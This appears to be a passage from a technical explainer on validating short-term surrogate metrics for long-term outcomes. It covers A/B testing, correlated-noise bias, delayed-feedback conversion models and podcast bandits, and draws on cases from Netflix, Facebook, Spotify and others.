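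The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, and an analyst who always answered "no effect" would have agreed with them about 79 percent of the time. The paper's other figures also imply that agreement was at most 92.5 percent. With the index, about 86.5 percent of arms had no significant effect, which is 7.5 points more than at 63 days, so the conclusions must have differed for at least 7.5 percent of arms. Recall is more informative because it covers only the arms with a significant effect at 63 days, and the index missed about a third of those.

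*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) is an extreme example of the same problem. It reports that early engagement metrics led to the right launch decision in 98.4 percent of cases on average, over 80 simulated tests built from two public datasets. But launching was the right decision in all 50 tests from one dataset and 29 of the 30 from the other. The best metrics led to a launch decision in all 80 tests, so always launching would have done just as well.

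As with GAIN, some agreement is built into the Netflix comparison, because the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average. If a change added one minute of viewing a day for 14 days and then had no effect, the 63-day average would still be 0.22 minutes a day higher. To make the average effect negative, the change would have to reduce viewing by more than 0.29 minutes a day over the remaining 49 days. If the treatment group happens to contain unusually keen viewers, they will also raise both estimates. Comparing the first 14 days with a later period that excludes them would be a harder test, and a more relevant one for a company that cares whether members are still subscribed next year.

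### When the early result has the wrong sign

Most of the 26 experts at the workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, didn't consider reversals of sign a common problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite the Netflix study and a 2012 report from Microsoft, whose researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants named exceptions, including games that push players hard to spend money and later lose them, some pricing experiments, and changes to the quality or relevance of content.

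The best-known reversals concern quality and relevance. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) documents two of the cases below, the Facebook ranking experiment and the YouTube one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | After one month, about 0.4% more posts viewed and higher activity by most measures | After two years, lower overall activity |
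| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout group's |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

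In each case, the early measurement favored the worse product. Clickbait gets clicks, a needless notification brings someone back to the app, and a person who gets bad search results has to search again. The harm shows up later, because people only gradually lose the habit of using a service. A ranking system rewarded for first-month activity would have learned to show more clickbait, and it would have looked successful in a one-month A/B test.

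Some of these cases are better documented than others, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. Cunningham and colleagues take the first-month Facebook figure from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a journalist's book, and they don't say how large the eventual decline was. The YouTube figures come from an executive's account, also in a book.

Even if the sign stays the same, an effect can grow or shrink enough to change a decision. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7 percent, but the gain later fell to 2.5 percent. The effects of advertising tend to grow instead. Google found that the effects of changing how many ads mobile users saw were still growing after many weeks. In an almost two-year experiment on the radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more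 than twice as large after one year as after two months. If the effect is lost listening, a company that weighed it against advertising revenue after two months could count less than half of the loss it would see after a year.

Retention, or whether people keep using a service, responds especially slowly. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 28 percent of it is visible on day 14. An analyst would then have to scale up a 14-day autosurrogate before weighing it against the change's downsides.

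These long-term outcomes are also business outcomes, so a company can validate a surrogate for continued use without learning whether its users are better off. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough to show up in a typical experiment, which is one reason platforms validate against retention instead.

### Why the public record can mislead

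Published cases probably make reversals look too common, because a reversal is more interesting to write about than an effect that stayed the same. Workshop participants agreed on this.

Companies may also miss reversals because they end experiments early. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and that they are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. If the early loss would have turned into a gain, nobody finds out. The notification experiment might have been recorded as a failure for this reason. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) recounts that Facebook's data scientists kept it running for a year because they had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, and usage then gradually rose again.

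Most of the evidence that reversals are rare also comes from comparisons that could not have detected slow ones. Netflix's comparison ended after 63 days, while Facebook's notification result took up to a year to reverse and its clickbait result up to two years. Microsoft counted a reversal only if the effect was significant in both directions, so an early gain that became a loss too small to detect would not count.

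In long experiments, companies often keep one group of users on an old version while they go on improving the new one, so the final result reflects a series of changes and can't be credited to any one of them. Short tests include too many heavy users, because people who don't open the app during the test week never enter the experiment. A surrogate that worked for the people in a short test may therefore fail in the long run because the people are different.

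The claim that "reversals are rare" is reasonable for ordinary changes over a couple of months, but there is too little evidence to support it for changes in content quality or for a horizon of a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that a company can learn a great deal about its surrogate from even a few of them.

### Why a regression across experiments is biased

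A company can also use long experiments to set a surrogate's weights, as in the method of Bibaut and colleagues. Workshop participants preferred weights set this way to ones fitted to observational data. However, the company needs at least as many long experiments as its index has components, and getting enough is difficult. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, but most last two weeks or less.

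A company with enough long experiments might plot each one's long-term effect against its short-term effect and fit a line. The slope of that line is biased, even though every point comes from a randomized experiment. Chance sometimes puts more loyal customers in the treatment group than in the control group. Loyal customers click more this week and also stay longer, so both estimated effects come out too high. When the control group gets more loyal customers, both come out too low. Across many experiments, the short-term and long-term estimates are therefore correlated even if no treatment had any effect. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error.

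Let b be the true slope, meaning the long-term effect that goes with each point of true short-term effect. V is the variance of the true short-term effects across experiments, N is the variance of the noise in the short-term estimates, and K is the covariance between the noise in the short-term and long-term estimates. A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance, so with many experiments the estimate tends to

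(bV + K) / (V + N)

Suppose the short-term metric has no value as a surrogate, so b = 0, and let V = 1, N = 4 and K = 2. The estimated slope is 2/5 = 0.4. An analyst would conclude that each extra point of short-term effect brings 0.4 points of long-term benefit, when it brings none.

Rearranging the formula shows where the 0.4 comes from:

(bV + K) / (V + N) = [V / (V + N)] × b + [N / (V + N)] × (K / N)

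The estimate is a weighted average of the true slope b and K/N, the slope the analyst would get by comparing individual customers within an experiment. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Most of the weight is on the customer-level slope, which is distorted by the confounding that the company ran experiments to avoid.

More experiments of the same size make the estimate more precise but don't move it away from 0.4. Larger experiments do help. If each has ten times as many customers, N falls to 0.4 and K to 0.2, so the estimated slope falls to 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. But every company has a limited number of customers to divide among its tests.

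An analyst can see the bias by shuffling the labels that record who got the treatment. Shuffling removes any true effects, so V is zero, but the estimated slope becomes K/N, or 0.5 in the example. The bias also appears in Amudala, where the 50 tests from the larger dataset are random slices of one advertising trial and so all have the same true effect. Their short-term and long-term estimates still have a correlation of 0.42 across the slices, which can only come from noise, though the paper counts it toward the metric's reliability.

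The size of the bias matters for newer methods too. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a treatment's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, they fit the regression only to past experiments with a similar early pattern. Their finding that treatment effects at DoorDash develop differently over time from ordinary outcomes (p = 0.00002) is a good reason to work with effects. It contradicts the combination of surrogacy and comparability that a linear surrogate index requires. Their method also predicted later experiments more accurately than methods that forecast each group's outcomes and subtract. However, their theory assumes experiments so large that sampling noise is negligible. They also score each prediction against an effect measured on the same customers,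 so a method can score better by predicting the noise that the two measurements share.

### Splitting each experiment in two

The fix is to estimate the two effects from different people. An analyst randomly splits each experiment's customers into halves A and B, then pairs the short-term effect estimated in half A with the long-term effect estimated in half B. Both halves got the same treatments, so the true effects are the same. But a chance surplus of loyal customers in half A doesn't affect the estimate from half B, so K drops out of the covariance, which now tends to bV.

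Dividing by the variance of the short-term estimates would still give the wrong slope. Each half has half the customers, so the noise variance doubles to 8, and a true slope of 0.5 would come out as 0.5/(1 + 8), or about 0.06. The analyst can instead divide by the covariance between the short-term effects in A and B. Because the noise in A is independent of the noise in B, this covariance tends to V and the ratio tends to bV/V = b.

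Splitting reduces precision. If the true effects are small, the estimate of V may be close to zero, and dividing by it can give absurd results. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used the same method to compute correlations for 69 metrics at the fashion retailer Zalando. Sixteen of them came out above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so the study uses the values only to rank the metrics.

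Sigerson and colleagues list other fixes. Analysts can estimate the noise covariance from customer-level data and subtract it. They can also use only the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters less, but the slope then depends on a few outliers and may not hold for ordinary changes.

None of this protects a surrogate that teams or models start to game after validation.

### Scoring the launch rule instead of the estimate

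A company that mainly cares about launch decisions can test its decision rule directly. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much Netflix's "north star" would have improved in total if the company had used a given rule to decide all its past experiments. "North star" is the industry's term for the outcome a business ultimately wants to improve, such as retention.

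The obvious way to calculate this is to apply the rule to each past experiment and add up the measured gains of the winners. The total is too high because some winners won by luck, and their measured gains include the luck. This is the winner's curse. Correlated noise makes it worse. Suppose a company launches every change with a positive estimated effect on a short-term metric. If true effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the average true gain is proportional to

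bV / √(V + N)

whereas the average measured gain is proportional to

(bV + K) / √(V + N)

The worthless metric from before has a true gain of zero and a measured gain of 2/√5, or about 0.89. A useful metric with a true slope of 0.5, the same V and N, and no shared noise has true and measured gains of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. By measured gain, the worthless metric appears four times as good as the useful one.

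Chou and colleagues use cross-validation to remove this error. They divide each experiment's members into, say, ten groups, choose the winner using nine of them, and measure its gain in the tenth. They repeat this with each group held out in turn and average the results. Luck in the nine groups doesn't carry over to the tenth. With ten groups, the worthless metric's expected score is zero and the useful one's is about 0.21. The useful metric scores slightly less than 0.22 because each decision uses only nine tenths of the data.

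They applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests. The existing rule was to launch the arm with the largest significant gain in an established short-term metric. One alternative was to do the same with a new metric. Another was to launch the arm with the largest gain in the new metric as long as either metric was significant. This either-metric rule looked far better than the new-metric rule without cross-validation, but about equally good with it. Netflix adopted the either-metric rule, which would have increased total gains by an estimated 33 percent over the existing rule.

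The p-value for that improvement was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is suggestive. Acting on it was still reasonable, because the change was easy to make and the likely gain was large. But since Chou and colleagues score rules by a north star measured during the tests, their method can't detect harm that begins after a test ends, and it would have counted the first-month gain from Facebook's clickbait change as a success.

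### Combining and choosing metrics

Sometimes a company can already measure the outcome it cares about, but too imprecisely to decide a typical test. It then has to choose between a precise surrogate and a noisy measurement of the real thing. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the size of the experiment. The best weights are approximately proportional to

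(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics, Ω is the covariance matrix of the measurements across individual users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. Γ contains the covariances of the true effects on the two metrics with the true effect on the north star. The term with Ω penalizes noisy metrics. As n grows, this penalty disappears and all the weight moves to the north star.

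Chou applied the formula to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms. The surrogate, labelled "clicks", changed significantly in about 60 percent of arms, and the north star, labelled "plays", in about 25 percent. With 5 million users per group, the median size, the best mix was 52 percent clicks and 48 percent plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group it was all clicks, and with 25 million it was about 90 percent plays. Correlated noise was a minor problem here because the spread of the estimated effects on clicks was about 12 times their standard error. N was therefore only about 1/144 of V + N, and the split-sample slope was close to the ordinary one.

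In simulations, Chou also found that when a company relies on the surrogate alone, a larger test makes it more likely to mistakenly launch a change that has no effect on the north star, unless the two metrics are perfectly aligned. A large test can detect even a tiny effect on clicks, whether or not the change affects plays. The washing-machine company would have this problem if it collected a million thumbs-up ratings and ignored the few thousand six-week verdicts it already had.

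Provenzano found that removing the shared noise can worsen a company's choice when it has to pick one surrogate from many candidates. Suppose the true effects of metric A have a covariance of 1.0 with the long-term effects and those of metric B have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. The shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, which makes the totals 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction leaves only the true covariances, which differ by 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments is as large as before, so the company needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the two metrics as reliably.

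This seems to be the situation at Zalando, where Provenzano studied 262 experiments. The north star metric was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, and only about a tenth of the variance in its measured effects came from real effects. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ranked a random pair of metrics correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a method that removed all the shared noise and 85 percent for one that corrected only for the noise in the surrogate itself. The methods ranked similarly on real experiments that Provenzano had held back, but none of the differences from the uncorrected method was statistically significant.

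The result doesn't justify scoring a surrogate on the same customers used to make the decision. When Provenzano did that with the held-back experiments, the uncorrected method's apparent reward rose from 0.249 to 0.562. The result also depends on shared noise being larger for the better metrics, as it tended to be at Zalando (the rank correlation was 0.65). Clicks may not fit this pattern. Loyal users click more, so clicks share a lot of noise with retention, but adding clickbait raises clicks and eventually drives people away. A company whose metrics behave this way would need the correction, and it can check whether they do by using split halves of its own past experiments.

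## Learning while outcomes are still arriving

A company can take weeks to decide whether to launch a change, but the shopping assistant recommends a washing machine every few minutes. By the time the first buyer gives her verdict, six weeks after her purchase, the assistant has advised thousands of other people. It can learn from their incomplete histories, such as those of visitors who haven't ordered and buyers who haven't complained, as long as it doesn't assume they never will.

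### When "no" may mean "not yet"

Advertising companies dealt with this problem early. Many get paid only if a user buys something, so they need to predict how likely a click is to lead to a purchase, which the industry calls a conversion. But a purchase can happen up to a month after the ad. If a company counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer, it will underestimate conversions, but if it waits a month for every click, its model will always be a month out of date.

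In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle proposed fitting two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a user ever buys, and the other predicts how long buyers take. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a buyer still hasn't bought after time a with probability e^(−λa), where λ is the rate at which buyers buy. The probability of seeing no purchase by time a is then

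(1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The part in brackets is the chance that the user never buys, and the rest is the chance that she buys later. Both p and λ depend on the characteristics of the user and the ad. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the purchases and non-purchases so far most probable.

Suppose 10 percent of users eventually buy, and half of those buyers do so within a week. Of 1,000 users, 50 have bought after a week and 950 haven't. Another 50 will buy later, so the probability that a user who hasn't bought after a week will eventually buy is 50/950, or about 5.3 percent. If delays are exponential, half of the remaining buyers buy each week, so the probability falls to 25/925, or 2.7 percent, after two weeks and to about 0.7 percent after four.

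The longer a user goes without buying, the more the formula counts her as a non-buyer. Immediately after a click, a is zero and the expression equals 1 for any p, so the user does not affect the estimate of p. After a long time, the expression is close to 1 − p, and she counts as a non-buyer. A naive model that treated all 950 users as non-buyers after a week would estimate a conversion rate of 5 percent, half the true rate.

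First-week purchases alone don't show whether buyers are few or slow. If 5 percent of clicks lead to a purchase in the first week, the final rate could be 5 percent, with all buyers quick, or 10 percent, with half of them slow. To tell these cases apart, the model needs older clicks or has to rely on the shape of the exponential curve. Chapelle's model assumes that the true conversion probability doesn't change over time and that nobody undoes a purchase. The second assumption is a poor one for a shop that accepts returns. The model is also slow to fit, so Safari and colleagues fit the naive model instead and correct its bias afterwards.

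Later researchers have reweighted recent clicks, corrected labels when a late purchase arrives, and estimated how far a wrong label has distorted a model so that they can undo the damage. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou now uses for advertising. It is based on the relation

short-window rate = long-window rate × share of buyers who buy within the short window

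In the example, 5 percent = 10 percent × 0.5. Each recent click trains the estimate of the long-window rate once, at the end of the short window. Later purchases train only the estimate of the delay.

The observed delays also need correcting, because today's purchases come from clicks on many different days. If the company ran a big campaign a week ago, unusually many of today's purchases will have a seven-day delay, even if buyers are no slower than before. The system therefore adjusts for the number of buyers it predicted from each earlier day's clicks. In a live A/B test, the system raised revenue by 1.9 percent and conversions by 2.1 percent.

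Sometimes the outcome is an amount of money, which can grow with each purchase. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, studied ad clicks that led to purchases on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. About 40 percent of the spending in the seven days after a click came immediately, and just over 60 percent came within a day. They trained one model on complete seven-day totals and another on the incomplete totals after each purchase. The second model ranked clicks better, scoring 0.8165 against 0.8055, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Spending patterns on Taobao change by the hour, so the newer data were more useful even though they were incomplete. But incomplete totals make the predictions too low, so an advertiser that bids according to predicted spending still has to correct them.

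### Choosing between new podcasts

A recommender system also influences which data it gets, since it learns how listeners respond to a podcast mostly by recommending that podcast. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for the ones it chose. A learner that always chooses the option that looks best so far may never find a better one, but a learner that keeps trying everything wastes many of its choices on worse options. The learner's regret is how much worse it does than if it had chosen the best option every time.

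For new podcasts, Spotify's long-term outcome is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. If Spotify waits for complete results, it learns nothing about a new show for two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) point out that the outcome becomes more predictable every day, which they call progressive feedback. In an earlier paper with the same main title, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) estimated that, with enough listeners, the first eight days of activity explain half of the variance in shows' average long-term engagement, and the first month explains 95 percent.

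The method starts with older shows whose listeners have complete 60-day histories. It uses them to estimate the average listening pattern, how much shows differ from that pattern, how much listeners of the same show differ from each other, and how activity on early days correlates with activity on later days. These estimates form a prior, or starting belief, about any new show. Each day, a Bayesian filter updates this belief with whatever activity has arrived, including partial histories.

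A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the update works. Suppose listeners of past shows averaged 1 active day in the first week and 4 active days in total. Shows' total averages had a standard deviation of 1.5 days and a correlation of 0.8 with their first-week averages. If n people have listened to a new show for a week, the filter's estimate of its total is

4 + [0.36 / (0.09 + 1.8/n)] × (first-week average − 1)

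Here 0.36 is the covariance between past shows' first-week and total averages, 0.09 is the variance of the first-week averages, and 1.8 is the variance between listeners of the same show. If 20 listeners average 1.3 days in the first week, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If 2,000 listeners average 1.3 days, it rises to about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Even a million listeners would leave the standard deviation at 0.9, because first-week listening only partly predicts what people will do in the second month. The standard deviation can fall further only as data from later weeks arrive.

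The system can then choose a show by Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s that draws one random value from the belief about each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose the system estimates that show A brings 4.5 days, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and show B brings 4.0 days, with a standard deviation of 1.2. B gets about 34 percent of the recommendations because it might well be better. If more data leave B's estimate at 4.0 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.3, its share falls to about 12 percent.

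### What early feedback is worth

Zhang and colleagues measure how much early data help by the value of progressive feedback (VoPF). Formally, it is the mutual information between a show's true average outcome and the feedback so far, given the complete results already available. When beliefs follow a normal distribution, it is

VoPF = ln(standard deviation with complete results only / standard deviation with all feedback)

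In the podcast example, a week of data from many listeners reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.9, so VoPF = ln(1.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51. VoPF would be zero if early activity were unrelated to later activity.

They then prove an upper bound on the expected regret per user. Leaving out a small rounding term, the bound is

e^(−VoPF) × σ × √(2K ln K / (σ²/τ² + n))

K is the number of shows, and n is now the number of users whose 60-day results are complete. σ is the standard deviation between listeners of the same show, and τ is the standard deviation between shows' true averages. Everything after e^(−VoPF) is the bound for a system that ignores partial results. In the example, e^(−0.51) is 0.6, so early feedback lowers the bound by 40 percent.

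The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With 200 shows, a τ of 1.5 and no complete results yet, it is 1.5 × √(400 × ln 200), or about 69 days of listening per user, which is longer than the 60-day window. Multiplying by 0.6 still leaves about 41 days. The bound is more useful for describing how regret shrinks as early feedback improves. In simulations with artificial data, the benefit of early feedback closely followed the VoPF.

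### Simulations and a live test

For a more realistic simulation, the researchers used records of listeners who had discovered one of 200 new Spotify podcasts. They trained the prior on 200 older shows and compared four versions of Thompson sampling that differed only in their feedback. The progressive version used each day's activity as it arrived, the delayed version used only complete 60-day results, and the day-two version used only whether a listener came back the day after discovering a show. The fourth version, an unrealistic "oracle", received all 60 days of activity immediately.

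The progressive version did almost as well as the oracle, while the delayed version had no outcomes to guide its choices for the first 60 days. McDonald and colleagues found that the day-two version kept up with the progressive version for about a month, but in the later paper it did about as badly as the delayed version for the first 60 days. In both papers, it settled on mediocre shows and didn't recover. When the researchers replaced one of 60 shows every day, the progressive version had less than half the regret of either the delayed or the day-two version.

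Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test in a live recommendation system that serves hundreds of millions of users. For both groups, Spotify ranked a shelf of podcasts by the probability that a user would try a show, multiplied by the expected number of days of listening if they did. The control group's estimate of listening days used only complete 60-day histories, while the treatment group's filter also used partial ones. The table gives the changes relative to the control group, per recommendation that appeared on a user's screen.

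| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | up nearly 30% | slightly down |
| Active days over 60 days | up over 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |
| Return days over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |

These are large effects for an A/B test, and Spotify adopted the method. But the control system gave every show without 60-day results the same default estimate of listening days, so it couldn't predict which new shows people would keep listening to. We therefore can't tell from the test how much better the filter is than a simpler surrogate, such as a prediction from the first 14 days. The figures also count only listening that began with a recommendation on the shelf. If users listened to these shows instead of other podcasts, their total listening may have grown much less.

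The live test didn't use Thompson sampling either. Spotify ranked shows by the filter's average estimate and did no deliberate exploration, so the evidence that exploration helps comes from simulations. Uncertainty still affected the ranking, because the filter keeps its estimate close to the average of past shows when a new show has few listeners. In the example, 20 enthusiastic listeners moved the estimate to only 4.6 for this reason, while 2,000 moved it to 5.2.

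### Treating a prediction as the outcome

*Targeting for long-term outcomes*, by Yang, Eckles, Dhillon and Aral, describes a simpler approach that the *Boston Globe* used to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper lowered the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers predicted each subscriber's three-year revenue with a surrogate index based on six months of payments and reading. They then looked for the targeting rule with the highest predicted revenue.

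The resulting rule gave the discount to 21 percent of subscribers and was predicted to gain $40 per subscriber over three years compared with giving no discounts. A second experiment in 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, led to a rule with a predicted gain of $30. The headline figure of $4–5 million in extra revenue is based on these predictions rather than on recorded revenue.

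The researchers checked the index against 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment. A rule learned from the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than one learned from actual revenue, with a 95 percent interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules agreed on 72 percent of subscribers. These results are encouraging, but the interval includes a substantial loss from relying on the index.

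As with launch decisions, the index can get the size of an effect wrong and still lead to the right choice. Its errors cost money only when it predicts a gain and the discount brings a loss, or the reverse.

The *Globe* also used a form of Thompson sampling. The researchers refitted the rule on many random resamples of the experimental data, and a subscriber's chance of an offer was the share of refitted rules that recommended one. This reflects uncertainty about who benefits from a discount, but it treats each subscriber's predicted revenue as known. Suppose the index overstates the benefit of every discount by $20. All the refitted rules then contain the same error, so nearly all of them may recommend a discount that loses money. Spotify's filter, by contrast, tracks how much of the long-term outcome is still unknown.

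This uncertainty matters most when a system makes decisions often and has much more data on some options than on others. Spotify, for example, ranks three-day-old shows against established ones every day. The *Globe* ran its campaigns almost a year apart and had six months of data on every subscriber when it built the index, so it lost less by ignoring the uncertainty in its predictions.

The *Globe* still benefited from trying new offers. Five of the six offers in the second experiment were new, and the researchers divided the subscribers selected for an offer among all six at random. The rule they learned afterwards gave the original $4.99 discount to fewer than 1 percent of subscribers, a smaller discount to about half, and only a thank-you email to another quarter. The *Globe* wouldn't have found this out by repeating only the offer that worked the first time.

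### When new content behaves unlike old content

Spotify's filter assumes that new shows come from the same distribution as old ones. Suppose a true-crime series releases all its episodes in one week, and 2,000 listeners average 1.3 active days. The filter from the example predicts 5.2 days in total, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But the series is over, and the true average is 1.5 days. The error is about four standard deviations, which would be almost impossible if the filter's assumption held. The standard deviation is based on how much past shows varied, so it doesn't reflect that this show is of a different kind.

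The filter corrects itself as the quiet days accumulate, and after 60 days it has complete results for the first listeners. But Spotify may have recommended the series to many people before the correction is large enough to matter. A surrogate index that stops at six months, by contrast, corrects its predictions only if someone refits it with later data.

A show that starts slowly and then becomes a habit has the opposite problem. The filter underrates it, so Thompson sampling seldom recommends it and few new listeners provide data. Its existing listeners can still raise the estimate by continuing to listen, but if there are only 20 of them, their data are noisy. Spotify's live system doesn't deliberately recommend such a show to gather more data, but it does learn from listeners who find the show in other ways, such as by searching.

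Separate priors for different categories, such as comedy and news, may help only a little, because McDonald and colleagues found that shows varied much more within categories than between them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned prior with an uninformative one, the progressive version did about as badly as the delayed version. The uninformative prior treated different days as unrelated, so a good first week was no evidence of a good fifth week. The filter is fast because it assumes that new shows resemble old ones, but the researchers offer no guarantee of when past data will produce an accurate prior.

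The *Globe* researchers saw signs of such a change between their two experiments. The $4.99 discount was the only offer in both, and its effects looked different in the first and sixth months, although the subscribers had similar characteristics. The researchers therefore used only the newer data to learn the next targeting rule. They also describe how an offer could make the index inaccurate, much as a temporary wage subsidy could. If an offer leads casual readers to a section that only devoted subscribers normally read, the index will overestimate how long those casual readers stay.

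Podcast makers could create the same problem on purpose. If they end every early episode on a cliffhanger, listeners will come back throughout the first week whether or not the show is good enough to keep them for two months.

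## Training a recommender for long-term value

A recommender scores each item it could show a user, such as a video or a product, and shows the items with the highest scores. The score for Spotify's podcast shelf included a long-term outcome, the number of days a listener would play the show. Most platforms care about a broader outcome, such as whether a user is still active months from now, which is measured per user rather than per item. If a user sees 3,000 videos in three months and is still active at the end, training a model directly on that outcome would give all 3,000 videos the same label, including the ones the user scrolled past.

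Each item also contributes very little to the long-term outcome. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring that contribution to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Platforms still have four main ways to get a usable training target, and many systems combine them.

| Training target | Data it needs | What it assumes |
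|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix of short-term predictions | Logs of clicks, saves and purchases, plus A/B tests to tune the weights | The mix tracks long-term value, usually with the same weights for everyone |
| Surrogate with a link to later visits | Months of each user's history | Raising the surrogate causes more visits |
| Learned value function | Recommendations and what users did afterwards, preferably with some random recommendations | The recorded facts about a user include whatever affects both what she sees and what she does later |
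| Retention itself as the reward | The time until each user's next visit | The system can separate its own influence from people's other reasons for coming back |

The weighted mix is the traditional choice. A platform predicts the probability p of each short-term reaction and adds the predictions up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

If a click has a weight of 1 and a save has a weight of 5, an item with a 20 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a save scores 0.25. An item with a 10 percent chance of a click and a 5 percent chance of a save scores 0.35 and ranks higher. Lowering the weight on saves to 2 changes the scores to 0.22 and 0.20 and reverses the order. Companies usually tune these weights with A/B tests, so the weights account for long-term effects only to the extent that the tests measure them.

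### When a video gets credit for its audience

The other three targets all require a model of what happens after a recommendation. Fitting this model to the platform's logs, the obvious source of data, is risky because heavy users click more and stay longer. Suppose heavy users are normally active on 25 of the next 30 days and light users on 5. Video A has no effect on this, while video B adds one active day for everybody. The existing recommender has shown A mostly to heavy users and B mostly to light users.

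| | Heavy users | Light users | Average in the logs | Average if shown at random to equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 25 days (90 people) | 5 days (10 people) | 23 days | 15 days |
| Video B | 26 days (10 people) | 6 days (90 people) | 8 days | 16 days |

A model fitted to the logs credits A with 15 more days than B, although B is the better video by one day. If the platform trains on this model, it will show everyone the videos that heavy users already watch.

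One remedy is to compare users with the same level of activity. In the example, this gives the right answer, because B is ahead by one day in both groups. But it corrects only for differences the platform has measured, and the platform has no data on which of two equally active users has next week off work.

Showing videos at random also removes the bias from unmeasured differences, but it doesn't remove the noise. If active days have a standard deviation of 10 and one recommendation typically adds 0.01 days, a conventional test needs about 16 million users per video (16 × 10² / 0.01²). No platform can run a test that large for every video, so platforms randomize a little and rely on modeling assumptions for the rest.

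Pinterest, where users browse and save images called Pins, found signs of the same problem in its own data. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active at most one day a week, to see which behavior on a given day preceded two weeks with at least three active days each. More clicks in a day, compared with the user's own past counts, predicted more activity later, but more clicks per Pin shown, relative to the user's recent norm, predicted less. Saves predicted more activity by either measure.

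This is probably because people click more on days when they browse more, and it is the browsing that correlates with later activity. The result doesn't prove that clicks are bad for retention, since a long browsing session lowers the ratio of clicks to Pins shown, which can itself produce a negative correlation. But a signal whose sign depends on how an analyst adjusts for browsing is a poor training target.

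### Choosing a surrogate for later visits

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for behavior that predicts later visits among people who start out equally active. They followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a platform with billions of users. Only 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors five months later. The people who became frequent visitors gradually explored more topics, but they also concentrated more of their consumption on a few favorites.

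The researchers trained a model to predict who would become a frequent visitor from users' behavior in the first four weeks. It scored 0.69, where chance would score 0.5. When they divided users into six groups by the number of items consumed in the first two weeks, the scores within groups were only 0.57 to 0.63, so part of the original score probably came from distinguishing more active users from less active ones. The variety of topics a user consumed and the time between homepage visits remained among the best predictors in most groups, so the researchers chose them as surrogates.

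They measured variety by entropy, which is zero if a user sticks to one topic and rises as she spreads her attention over more topics. They then multiplied the recommender's usual reward by

e^(5 × change in entropy)

If a user has watched nine cooking videos and nothing else in two weeks, watching a gardening video raises her entropy from 0 to about 0.33 and makes the reward about five times its usual size. A tenth cooking video leaves the reward unchanged. The cruder homepage surrogate made the reward for an item 11 times its usual size if the user later came back to the homepage soon enough and properly consumed something there.

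In live experiments, rewarding either surrogate increased how often people visited. The homepage surrogate did so mainly among infrequent visitors, and the gains from the variety surrogate grew during the experiment. These results are much better evidence than the predictions, because the researchers randomly assigned users to the old or the new reward. The homepage result is less surprising, since a visit to the homepage is itself a visit to the platform.

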